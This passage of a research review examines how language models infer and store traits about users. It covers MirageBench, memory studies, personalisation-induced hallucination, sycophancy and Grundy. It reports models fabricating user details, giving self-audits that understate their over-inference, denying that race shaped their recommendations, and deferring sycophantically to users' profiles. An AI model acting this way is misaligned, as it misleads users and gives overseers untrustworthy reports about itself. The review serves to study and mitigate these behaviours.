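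The gap could also arise because some personas' statements contain more information than others. The powerlifting teacher's three statements mention his job, his knitting, his girlfriend and his deadlift, which tells a model more than Alex's statements do. Neutral personas had a rate of 43.9%, almost the same as stereotypical ones, so surprising facts seem to lower the rate, rather than stereotypical facts raising it. To separate the effect of surprise from that of the amount of information, the test would need statements that are equally informative.

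Some types of text also require details the model does not have. A letter of recommendation has to name achievements, so the models wrote that the user had shown exceptional leadership or mentored junior colleagues. Only 7.8% of the claims in these letters rested on stereotypes, but 40.4% were fabricated. This suggests the models were following the genre's conventions more than forming an impression of the user. A letter with blanks for the user to fill in would avoid the fabrication, but it would not satisfy the request to "make it convincing".

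### How much the test conditions matter

The instruction to be specific and personalised probably raises the rates. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the test without it, or with an instruction to avoid guessing, so the size of its effect is unknown. Two of the tasks also ask for guesses outright, such as what the model thinks the user's home looks like. The four classes do not distinguish guesses presented as guesses from flat statements, so "you might have a few plants" and "you have a few plants" can both count as fabricated.

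The judge also ignores what the request implies. If a user asks for a weekend plan and the response mentions that the user is planning a weekend trip, the judge counts the claim as fabricated, because none of the three statements mentions travel. Sun and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that an assistant has no special access to the user's intentions. But most people would take the request as evidence that the user is interested in the trip. Sun and colleagues accept that their rates are an upper bound for tasks of this kind.

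Long-term users reveal far more than three facts, and studies of real conversations find lower rates of unsupported claims. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about users who donated their data. GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported by the conversations, and 4% as unsupported. For instance, someone who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the note "User likes Nirvana." The weakly supported and unsupported notes averaged about three per person among the 65 people who had any notes.

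The actual number may be lower still, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. But the study covers only individual saved notes, not the running summary that ChatGPT also keeps. Saving a note is also easier than describing someone's home, because the system doesn't have to save one when it has learned nothing.

Asking users directly gives another estimate. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws conclusions about people from their ChatGPT history and showed the results to 18 users. Of the 215 inferences they rated, participants considered 77.2% accurate, were neutral about 7.0%, and rejected about 15.8%. They found 10.2% both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Participants chose half of the inferences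 themselves, and the other half were the most sensitive of those left in each category, so the percentages do not describe a typical inference.

Zhang and colleagues found similar mistakes in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,225 cases in which annotators were unsure about an attribute. In 53.9%, the model had inferred a lasting trait from narrow evidence, as in the French example. In 20.3%, the evidence was missing from the excerpt. In another 16.1%, the model had confused the content of a task with facts about the user, for example by crediting someone with five years of marketing experience because they had asked for a fictional cover letter. Problems were about 22 percentage points more common in real conversations than in synthetic ones, so synthetic tests can also make a model look better than it is.

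These results suggest that MirageBench's 42% is a poor estimate of how much of an ordinary assistant's memory is wrong. The figure applies when a model must write something personal with very little information about the user. This is often the case with new users, and with anyone whose profile is as short as "finance manager".

### Whether models notice

After each response in MirageBench, the same model extracted its own claims about the user and sorted them into the four classes. The table compares the resulting self-reported over-inference rate with the judge's. The last column, AUROC, measures how well the model's self-reports separate its worse responses from its better ones. It is the probability that the self-reported rate is higher for a response the judge rated above that model's median over-inference rate than for one rated at or below it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a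 perfect ranking 1.

| Model | Judge's rate | Self-reported rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.6% | 49.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% | 0.80 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 49.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 44.5% | 45.4% | 0.83 |
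| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 44.6% | 33.0% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 20.1% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 45.4% | 40.8% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% | 0.58 |

Eight of the 12 models scored at least 0.75, so a developer could use a model's self-audit to decide which of its responses need checking. The self-reported rates are much less useful for choosing between models. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate of over-inference but the highest rate according to the judge. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher judged rates.

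Sun and colleagues call this the "Self-Monitoring Inversion" but describe it as exploratory. The sample is only twelve models, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.90 to +0.06) includes zero. Much of the effect comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and without them the correlation weakens to −0.33. The results are good reason not to choose a model by its self-reported rate, but they do not establish that a low rate is generally a bad sign.

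Models may apply different standards when they label their claims. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini call nearly everything reasonable, while Claude, GLM and Kimi readily flag their own inferences. The judge and the models also divide the text differently: GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in each of its responses, while the judge found 12. If a model splits one invented scene into ten claims and the judge splits it into two, their rates can differ even when they agree about what the model invented.

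Models do much better when asked to list their inferences. Sun and colleagues gave each model the same three statements and asked for every claim it could reasonably infer, with its reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can identify unwarranted inferences but make them anyway when the task calls for personal details. The comparison is imperfect because the judge's instructions use "incorrect" for claims that conflict with the hidden profile, whereas over-inference refers to claims that lack evidence, which may still be true. The word "reasonably" also encourages caution, and a list does not have to sound like a dating profile. Still, the contrast suggests having the model list what it can infer before it writes, although a planning step can also contain invented traits, including in SCOPE.

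### Traits inferred from stereotyped cues

MirageBench counts only the claims that appear in a response, but a model can also infer things about the user that it never states. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for such inferences in three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user says hello and then asks for advice over six rounds. Only some users state their age, gender, race or socio-economic status at the start. The topics are either neutral, such as bread and water, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

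Neplenbroek and colleagues examined what the models had inferred by training linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict either the user's group or that the model has no information. When users had not stated their race, the probe for Gemma predicted an Asian user in 7.4% of conversations about neutral topics and 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the figures were zero and 24.6%.

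When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more for some groups and models. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user visiting a festival of their own culture and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop. Kantharuban and colleagues similarly found that models denied that a user's race had affected their recommendations, although it had.

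After several rounds about miso soup, the probes may partly be detecting the topic of conversation rather than the model's inference about the user, because they were trained on introductions in which users stated their identity. For most attributes, Gemma's probe also became more erratic as neutral conversations went on. The indirect answers are better evidence because users would see them, but they showed a less consistent effect.

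The problem was smaller when users stated their identity, but it persisted. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe for Llama predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by adding a signal for the stated group to the model's internal activity while it generated an answer. Afterwards, the stated group was the model's most likely description of the user in more than 77% of conversations. If the signal was too strong, the answer consisted only of the group's name. The method also depended on knowing the right group. When users had not stated an identity, pushing the model towards "no information" led it to mention the stereotyped group more often in its answers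 to indirect questions.

### What happens when a model saves its guesses

An invented trait may do little harm in a single answer, but if the assistant saves it, the assistant can later treat it as something the user said. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot to see how such guesses build up. Each model started with three facts about a user, then read eight new messages one at a time, updating a structured memory after each. The memory had fields for observed facts, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions.

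On average, GPT-5.5's memory grew from 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 104.5, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their attributes from one round to the next. GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-8B removed more than 70%, so they mostly replaced their memories each round. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 inferred early on that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this inference even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

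The pilot used only two personas, and its instructions encouraged the memory to grow. Models had to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and fields such as "predictions" are hard to fill in without guessing. Some growth is also appropriate because each message contains new information, and the pilot did not measure how many stored attributes lacked support. The differences between models are more informative because all the models had the same instructions. They show that some models keep almost everything they infer, at least when told to be reluctant to delete.

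Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related process over 100 rounds in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*. They gave six models ordinary exam-style questions, up to 30% of which they had rewritten to include a prejudice, for example by having the user blame a setback at work on a particular group. The models stored these exchanges using one of three memory systems. Every 20 rounds, the researchers had the models make decisions about people who differed only in one characteristic, such as race or age. The decisions included estimating salaries and creditworthiness on a scale from 0 to 100.

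Their measure of bias is the spread of the average scores across groups:

bias = √[ (1/K) · Σ (sₖ − s̄)² ],

where K is the number of groups, sₖ is the average score of group k, and s̄ is the mean of these averages. If a model gives one group an average of 60 and another an average of 70, the bias is 5. A model that treats both alike scores 0.

With 30% of the messages rewritten, bias grew by 5.65 points over 80 rounds for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the memory system mem0, and by 0.23 points for Claude 3 Haiku with the memory system Letta. Prejudice about one characteristic often affected decisions about others. When the researchers introduced a single type of bias, other types increased in about 70% of comparisons, whereas random changes would produce increases in about half. But prejudice about age often reduced the other biases.

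This experiment shows that stored remarks can affect decisions on unrelated subjects many rounds later, and a stored guess about the user could cause harm in the same way. It does not show that a model's own guesses about a user become stronger in memory, because the prejudice came from the user's messages and the decisions concerned third parties.

### Labelling stored claims

Sun and colleagues propose that memory systems give every stored item a provenance tag, a label that records where it came from. The tag would mark the item as something the user stated, an inference linked to its evidence, or something the model generated without evidence. Alex's job would be tagged as stated, "climbs regularly" as an inference linked to the message about last weekend, and the record collection as having no evidence. An assistant could then treat items without evidence as hypotheses and ask the user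 before relying on them. The proposal is sensible, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

A tag is useful only if it survives when the system condenses its notes. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 uncertain claims in two ways, once with the uncertainty in a labelled field and once with it in brackets within the sentence. A model then had to fit each claim and seven other notes into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty of 30.3% of the claims with a labelled field and 14.4% of those with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed text longer did not help. The limits were much tighter than a real memory system would normally impose, so the advantage of the labelled field is more informative than the low percentages.

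The model that reads the memory also has to take the tag into account. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports that common memory products turn tentative remarks into flat statements, and that an "unverified" label only sometimes makes up for this. In one test, an assistant approved or rejected expenses using a stored budget that was outdated and too high. Labelling the budget as unverified reduced wrong decisions from 67% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-4o-mini remained at 66%. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory prevented nearly all the errors, but it also made the models refuse to decide anything in a similar test where the memories were correct. The models did well when they could check the memory against a reliable second source, which for personal traits would most obviously be the user.

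Ma and colleagues tested a different kind of tag, in which a separate model checks memories for prejudice and labels what it finds. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, bias grew 43% to 55% less than without tags. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, results were inconsistent, and bias sometimes grew more than without tags. A system that relies on a model to label its own inferences could have the same weakness, particularly if the model, like Qwen3-8B, rates nearly everything as reasonable.

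Checking claims before storing them may work better than labelling them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on human judgements to find doubtful attributes, which the original model then revised. The classifier caught 93% of the problematic attributes, although about four in ten of the attributes it flagged were acceptable. In a trial with 250 attributes, revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%. The trial did not show whether the revised attributes were still specific enough to be useful.

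Users can catch some of the remaining mistakes. Woodward suggests telling Gemini when it has drawn the wrong conclusion, and one participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to tell the tool "I only asked you one time" after it had treated a single request as a habit. But people can only correct inferences they know about, and Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of its notes without an explicit request from the user.

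## How a profile alters answers about the world

Accurate information about a user can cause a model to get something else wrong, an error called a personalisation-induced hallucination. Suppose a user has often discussed a favourite novelist and then asks who wrote a different book from the same period. The model names the favourite novelist, even though it names the right author when it doesn't have the user's history.

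Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, define the error with a formula. (They are not the team behind MirageBench.) Let y* be the correct answer to question x. As before, y₀ is the model's answer without user information, and yᵤ is its answer with user information u. Then

Hall(x, u) = 1 if y₀ = y* and yᵤ ≠ y*, and 0 otherwise.

### Flips in both directions

A profile can also correct an answer, for example by showing which meaning of an ambiguous word the user has in mind. Imagine a test of 100 questions with these results:

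| | Right with profile | Wrong with profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without profile | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Wrong without profile | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, a net loss of three correct answers, but the formula counts eight hallucinations. If the profile had corrected eight answers instead of five, accuracy would have stayed at 70%, and the profile would still have made eight correct answers wrong. The number of hallucinations is therefore at least as large as the net loss. The drop of up to 4.3% that Wang and colleagues found on standard tests is also a net figure.

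Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, count the same flips but divide them by the number of questions the model first got right. They call the result the breakage rate, which is 8/70, or 11.4%, in the example. They gave 14 models multiple-choice questions together with a user preference, such as a wish for concise answers. GPT-4.1 had a breakage rate of 5%, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, had 26%.

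These preferences could cause errors even when they contained no false belief. A preference for brevity could make a model skip necessary steps on questions that required complex reasoning. On the short questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, preferences for context or practical examples caused more errors than preferences for brevity.

Some changes in a model's answers have little to do with the user, because almost any extra text in a prompt can change a borderline answer. A careful test therefore also needs a control, such as somebody else's profile.

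### PFQABench

To measure the problem, Sun and colleagues built PFQABench, which has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half are personal questions that the model can answer only from the user's history. The other half are factual questions whose answers don't depend on the user. The histories come from LongMemEval, a collection of long simulated conversations, and the factual questions come from two public datasets of questions that require combining several facts.

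The researchers chose PFQABench's factual questions to be confusing. For each of a user's past conversations, a search found the ten factual questions closest to it in meaning. The researchers ranked these candidates by how often the search returned them and how closely they matched, kept the top 100, and sampled one. The sampled question resembles the user's past conversations but can't be answered from them. PFQABench therefore tests difficult cases and provides little evidence of how often models answer ordinary questions wrongly.

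Sun and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 (September 2024). Each model received the user's history in four ways, including retrieved conversations and written summaries. Accuracy on the 250 factual test questions averaged 24%, ranging from 8.8% to 40.4% across the 12 combinations of model and method. Accuracy on the 250 personal questions averaged 36%.

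The factual scores are very low, but the main results don't include the models' accuracy without any history, so they don't show how much of the failure the history caused. The prompts also make the scores hard to interpret, because the instructions were to answer from the chat history or the summary, which did not contain the answer. A model that followed them and replied that the history didn't mention the subject would get no credit, although that reply is unhelpful rather than factually wrong.

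A further experiment gives better evidence that the history itself lowers factual accuracy. When Sun and colleagues put more of the history into the prompt, accuracy fell in all three models, even though the instruction to use it was no stronger.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a newer model's accuracy with and without memory in *MemSyco-Bench*. They asked objective questions after conversations designed to mislead, in which the user had shown a familiarity or preference that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% correctly without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with it, depending on which of seven memory systems was used. The older and smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to between 26.0% and 36.0%. Memory may also have corrected some answers, so it must have spoiled at least about 11 in every 100 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers, apart from random variation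 between runs.

### Does user information overlap with facts?

Sun and colleagues propose a cause inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has read so far. Let h(x) be the hidden state for the question alone and h(x, u) the hidden state when the prompt also contains user information. The difference is the shift that personalisation produces:

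vᵤ = h(x, u) − h(x).

Hidden states can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to factual knowledge. Sun and colleagues argue that vᵤ is usually not at right angles to those directions, so adding it also moves the hidden state along them, sometimes towards a wrong answer. They call this overlap "representational entanglement".

Their main evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B. For each factual question, they averaged the final layer's hidden states over the whole response, once with the user's history and once without. They then compared the two averages, a and b, by cosine similarity:

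cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity was significantly lower when the personalised response was a hallucination than when it was true (p < 0.001).

Almost any explanation would predict this result, because a hallucinated response differs in content from a correct one, and different text produces different hidden states. The measurement also doesn't identify a factual direction, so it can't show that the shift overlaps with one.

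In a second analysis, Sun and colleagues avoided comparing different texts by attaching the same answer to the prompts with and without history. They then checked how strongly each layer predicted the correct words. History made the correct answer less likely in the middle and later layers when it had led to a mistake, and more likely when the question depended on it. This helps locate the change, but the researchers had picked these cases because history altered the outcome, so the correct answer had to become more or less likely somewhere in the model.

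The overlap explanation is still plausible, but simpler ones fit the same evidence. The model may copy a familiar name from the prompt or follow the instruction to answer from the chat history.

### Removing the shift

Sun and colleagues propose Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), a three-step remedy that changes the model's hidden state while the model is generating its answer.

The first is to choose a layer. For each layer, FPPS calculates the perplexity of the correct answer, a measure of how much the answer surprises the model:

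PPL = exp[ −(1/T) · Σ log pₜ ],

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer and pₜ is the probability of token t. The relative effect of the user's history on a layer is

Δ = |PPL(with history) − PPL(without history)| / PPL(with history).

FPPS uses the layer where Δ is most consistently large, both for factual questions that the model gets wrong because of the user's history and for personal questions that the history helps it answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is layer 25 of 32.

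Next, a probe uses the hidden state at the chosen layer to estimate the risk as p̂, a number between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues trained the probe on the same two kinds of question, so a high p̂ means that the state resembles those from factual questions where the user's history made the answer wrong.

The last step adjusts the hidden state, and it comes in three variants. The hard variant, FPPS-H, subtracts vᵤ whenever p̂ reaches a threshold τ. This returns the state to h(x), as if the user's history were absent. The soft variant, FPPS-S, never removes the shift completely. It changes the state to

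h(x, u) + γ(p̂ − 0.5)s,

where γ sets the strength. The vector s runs from the average state for personal questions that the model answers correctly only with history to the average state for factual questions that it answers correctly without it. With γ = 3, a risk of 0.8 moves the state by 0.9s towards the factual average, and a risk of 0.2 moves it equally far the other way.

The mixed variant, FPPS-M, removes the shift at or above the threshold and uses the soft adjustment below it. For Llama 3.1 8B the threshold is 0.5, so the soft adjustment only increases the model's reliance on the user's history.

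The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models and four ways of supplying history. One published FPPS-H result is internally inconsistent, but correcting it would change an average by less than half a point.

| Method | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36% | 24% |
| FPPS-H (hard) | 31% | 79% |
| FPPS-S (soft) | 36% | 29% |
| FPPS-M (mixed) | 35% | 79% |

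FPPS-H gains 55 percentage points on factual questions and loses five on personal ones. FPPS-S loses no points but corrects few errors. FPPS-M keeps nearly all the factual gain and loses about one point. The 79% also suggests that the models could have answered most of the factual questions without the history, which the main results don't show directly.

These gains may depend on how neatly PFQABench separates its questions. Every spoiled example in the probe's training data is a factual question and every helpful one is a personal question, so a probe that only learned to tell the two types apart would do well. Many real questions are both factual and personal, such as whether grapefruit is safe with the medicine a user takes. Removing the user's history would then remove the name of the medicine. FPPS-H and FPPS-M also take extra computation because they need the hidden state both with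 and without the history, and every version of FPPS requires access to the model's internals.

Okite and colleagues offer a simpler method that works with any model. In Pref-Aligner, one model call answers the question without seeing the user's preferences, and a second call edits the answer to suit them. The share of responses that were wrong or ignored the preference fell from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral 8x7B and from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama 3 70B. Answering before seeing the preferences works for preferences about style, but the first call would have the same problem with the grapefruit question.

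### Simulated students

Wrong answers matter more if users learn from them. Sun and colleagues tested the effect on learning with simulated students, which were Llama models with one or three billion parameters. Larger models acted as teachers, and each student asked about 100 facts it did not know until it was satisfied. Students with a personalised teacher scored 10.5% lower on average than students with an ordinary one. FPPS-M improved their accuracy by 7.0%.

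No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human learner would lose. The ordinary teacher was also told to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher was told to answer concisely from the chat history. A short explanation could be worse for learning even if the user's history did no harm.

### Agreeing with the user

Many personalised mistakes are sycophantic, meaning the model shifts its answer towards what the user already believes or prefers. A profile can cause this even when the question is neutral. *PersistBench* includes cases where the model defers to attributes it has only inferred, so an invented trait could have the same effect as a stated opinion.

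PRISK, the framework for side effects described earlier, tests two forms of sycophancy. The first is taking the user's side in a conflict. Wang and colleagues tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where the community had blamed the poster. The second is adopting the user's preference when a question calls for a neutral answer. An LLM judge compares each personalised response with a general one, and the resulting scores run from 0, the most drift towards the user, to 100, no drift.

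The average score across 13 models fell from 87 without user information to 67 with memory alone, 31 with a profile, and 25 with both. With a profile, GPT-5.4 fell from 76.2 to 10.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 49.0 to 1.2. One of the largest drops, from 55.1 to 0.9, is attributed to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper's text but to Gemini 2.5 Pro in its main table. The table is probably right, because Flash is also listed in the text as one of only two models that kept at least half of their score, which matches its fall from 99.8 to 59.5 in the table.

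Wang and colleagues tested whether the preference itself was responsible by reversing it, so that a profile that had favoured option A now favoured option B. After the reversal, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the preference was the cause. However, the test used queries that had already produced sycophantic responses, so the 94.8% figure does not apply to all answers.

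The same analysis tested each query under 20 personalisation conditions. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three-quarters of the personas triggered sycophancy, while only 5.5% of the queries were sensitive to a few particular personas. It seems that most profiles can change the model's answer to a susceptible question, and that the stated preference determines the direction of the change.

Self-reflection had greatly reduced irrelevant personalisation, but it helped only partly here. With both profile and memory in the prompt, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 20.3 to 48.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.4 to 21.0, both still far below the models' scores without user information.

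### Matched profiles in 14 models

A low PRISK score does not always mean that an answer is wrong. A user who prefers trains to planes may want advice that leans towards trains. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta described a test that separates justified from unjustified agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of synthetic users, each intended to draw out undue agreement, and labelled the claim in each message in advance, for example as false or contested. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction.

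The researchers tested 14 models, varying what came before the message. The table shows the average change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone.

| Text before the user's message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
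| Long conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another persona's profile | Little change |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.45 |

A matching profile directly before the message raised the rate in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another persona's profile made little difference, so extra text about a person does not by itself explain the increase. The effect weakened when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message. The profile's position in the prompt may therefore matter as well as its content.

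The average increase is far smaller than the 56-point fall in PRISK, mainly because the two tests measure different things. PRISK's score falls whenever an answer shifts towards the user, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only failures to correct a claim. Their figure better indicates how often a profile leads a model to endorse something it should have challenged. But the messages in their test came from synthetic users and deliberately invited agreement, and some claims were about personal experiences that nobody can check. A matching profile could make such a claim more believable, so some of the extra agreement may be reasonable.

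The way an assistant stores conversations can make it more sycophantic. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Across three memory systems and five model families, memory produced up to 40% more sycophancy than giving the model the conversation itself. The main cause appeared to be the step that extracts short notes from the user's messages, because it kept the misconception and discarded the context that corrected it.

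Telling a model to be careful with memory has mixed results. Xiang and colleagues reminded DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. The reminder improved performance on conflicts between memory and evidence by 31.6% when the model had the full conversation history, but it reduced performance on questions that called for personalisation by 13% to 21% across the set-ups they tested. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered average performance in every set-up.

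### Who gets the less accurate answer

A profile can reduce accuracy even if it contains no opinion for the model to agree with. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three models, leading at the time but now several generations old, on factual questions and common misconceptions. Undesirable behaviour, including inaccurate and untruthful answers, was more common for users who were less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States. Those users may also be less able to check an answer.

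Similar differences appear in emotional reasoning, or working out what somebody feels and what would help. In *The Personalization Trap* (ACL 2026), Fang, Xu and colleagues asked whether a model interprets stress differently when it remembers the user as a single mother with two jobs rather than a wealthy executive. They gave 15 models human-validated tests of emotional intelligence, pairing the same scenarios with different user profiles. The models' interpretations varied with the profile, although the correct answers did not depend on the user. Several of the strongest models were more accurate when the profile described a socially advantaged person.

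Accuracy is a weaker standard here than for a question about a capital city, because the answer key relies on human judgement about emotions. But the key is the same for every profile, so differences in accuracy can still reveal unequal treatment. An assistant with this bias could misread situations more often for users who have the least support elsewhere.

A follow-up, *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers questions with no single correct answer. It assigns each step of a model's stated reasoning to a category of values, then compares the sequence with and without a remembered attribute such as age, occupation or disability. In four models, the attributes changed the reasoning by a medium to large amount, beyond the variation that meaningless changes to the prompt produced, though the final answers still looked plausible. Such a change is not necessarily a mistake, since a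 60-year-old and a 25-year-old may have different things to consider before changing careers.

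## How structured user modelling works

Structured user modelling is much older than chat assistants. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Elaine Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels. Grundy started with little more than a user's name and a few typed words, so most of its user model was guesswork. It stored each guess as a separate entry, with a confidence rating and the reason for the guess.

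### Grundy's record of a reader

Grundy's guesses came from stereotypes, which Rich defined as clusters of traits that often occur together. By the end of her experiment, the program had 90 stereotypes and 115 triggers that could activate them. A male first name, for example, activated the "man" stereotype, which predicted a liking for fast plots and little interest in romance. An "any person" stereotype supplied cautious default values until better ones were available.

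Each entry in the user model has a trait, a value, a rating and one or more justifications. Most values run from −5 to 5, and ratings run from 0 to 1,000. The table shows some entries for a woman who told Grundy that she was a feminist and an intellectual.

| Trait | Value | Rating | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female | 1,000 | Female first name |
| Politics | Liberal | 910 | Feminist, intellectual |
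| Education | 5 | 900 | Intellectual |
| Tolerance of violence | −5 | 597 | Woman |
| Piety | −3 | 423 | Woman, feminist, intellectual |
| Interest in suspense | 0 | 100 | Any person |

When stereotypes disagreed about a numerical trait, Grundy averaged their predictions, giving more weight to those with higher ratings:

value = Σ rᵢvᵢ / Σ rᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value that stereotype i predicts and rᵢ is the rating of that prediction. Suppose one stereotype predicts a piety of −5 with a rating of 800, and another predicts 3 with a rating of 400. The result is (−4,000 + 1,200) / 1,200, or about −2.3. Grundy also gave the combined entry a rating that reflected the conflict, which helps to explain why piety has such a low rating in the table.

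A paragraph in a prompt might describe the same woman as an educated, liberal reader who is not religious and dislikes violence, which makes all four traits look equally certain. In Grundy's record, the only justification for the dislike of violence is that she is a woman, and a developer who notices this can delete the entry. These justifications serve much the same purpose as the provenance tags that MirageBench proposed 47 years later.

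Grundy also used the justifications to correct itself. A user called John Greene described himself with words such as "humorous", "eccentric" and "jewish". Grundy inferred from "jewish" that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions. It suggested a novel about a girl who goes to Catholic schools and almost becomes a nun, but Greene said it didn't appeal to him.

Grundy's next questions covered its reasons for choosing the book. Greene said the problem wasn't the depth of the characters, the amount of romance or the politics. When the relationship of man to God came up, he said he wasn't interested. Grundy changed that entry, kept the others and ended the questions. It ordered the questions by how likely each reason was to be the problem and how low its rating was, so the least certain guesses came first.

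Twenty-three people used Grundy. They liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books it chose with its user models (72%), and 54 of the 114 it chose at random (47%). Grundy also used the user models to pick which features of a book to mention, but picked those features at random for the random books. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better descriptions. Participants also did not have to read the books before judging them.

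A guess can be justified and still be wrong. Grundy predicted that ten of the users would be interested in the conflict between art and science. Nine were, but the tenth was not, although he fitted three stereotypes that predicted it. Many of Grundy's entries would count as over-inference by MirageBench's standard, including Greene's supposed interest in religion. The program's advantage was that it could find the bad guess and remove it.

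### From a transcript to a list of facts

Kirstein and colleagues' SCOPE method has a language model reason about the reader before choosing content. It works inside FRAME, their meeting summarisation system, which splits the task into steps, each with its own prompt.

FRAME first extracts facts from the transcript. Each fact pairs a claim with the minimum context a reader needs to understand it. In one meeting about speech recognition, the claim "Without the neural network, the performance is better" comes with a note on who said it and what it implied. The extraction prompt tells the model to leave out filler, vague remarks and anything the transcript doesn't state. A second prompt checks the facts against the transcript. In a sample of 150 facts, this check changed eight.

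For a general summary, the model would next score each fact for importance from 1 to 10. Decisions usually get 9 or 10, and background details get 3 or less. Facts that score at least 8 become the main points of an outline, and those with 6 or 7 provide supporting detail. With SCOPE, the model first narrows the facts to those that matter to one reader.

### Nine questions

The SCOPE prompt contains the reader's profile and the full list of facts. It instructs the model to write out answers to nine questions, in order, before selecting anything. Kirstein and colleagues divided the questions into four phases and based the procedure on research in which people explained their thinking as they worked.

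| Phase | What the model has to answer |
|---|---|
| Planning | 1. What do you already know? 2. What project are you working on? 3. What are your main interests and goals? |
| Initial assessment | 4. Which facts are most relevant to your role, and why? 5. Is anything urgent? 6. What needs simplifying or more context? 7. On a second look, what concrete examples show why the selected facts matter? |
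| Controlling | 8. Which facts are irrelevant to your role, and why? |
| Evaluation | 9. Which topics were hard to classify? |

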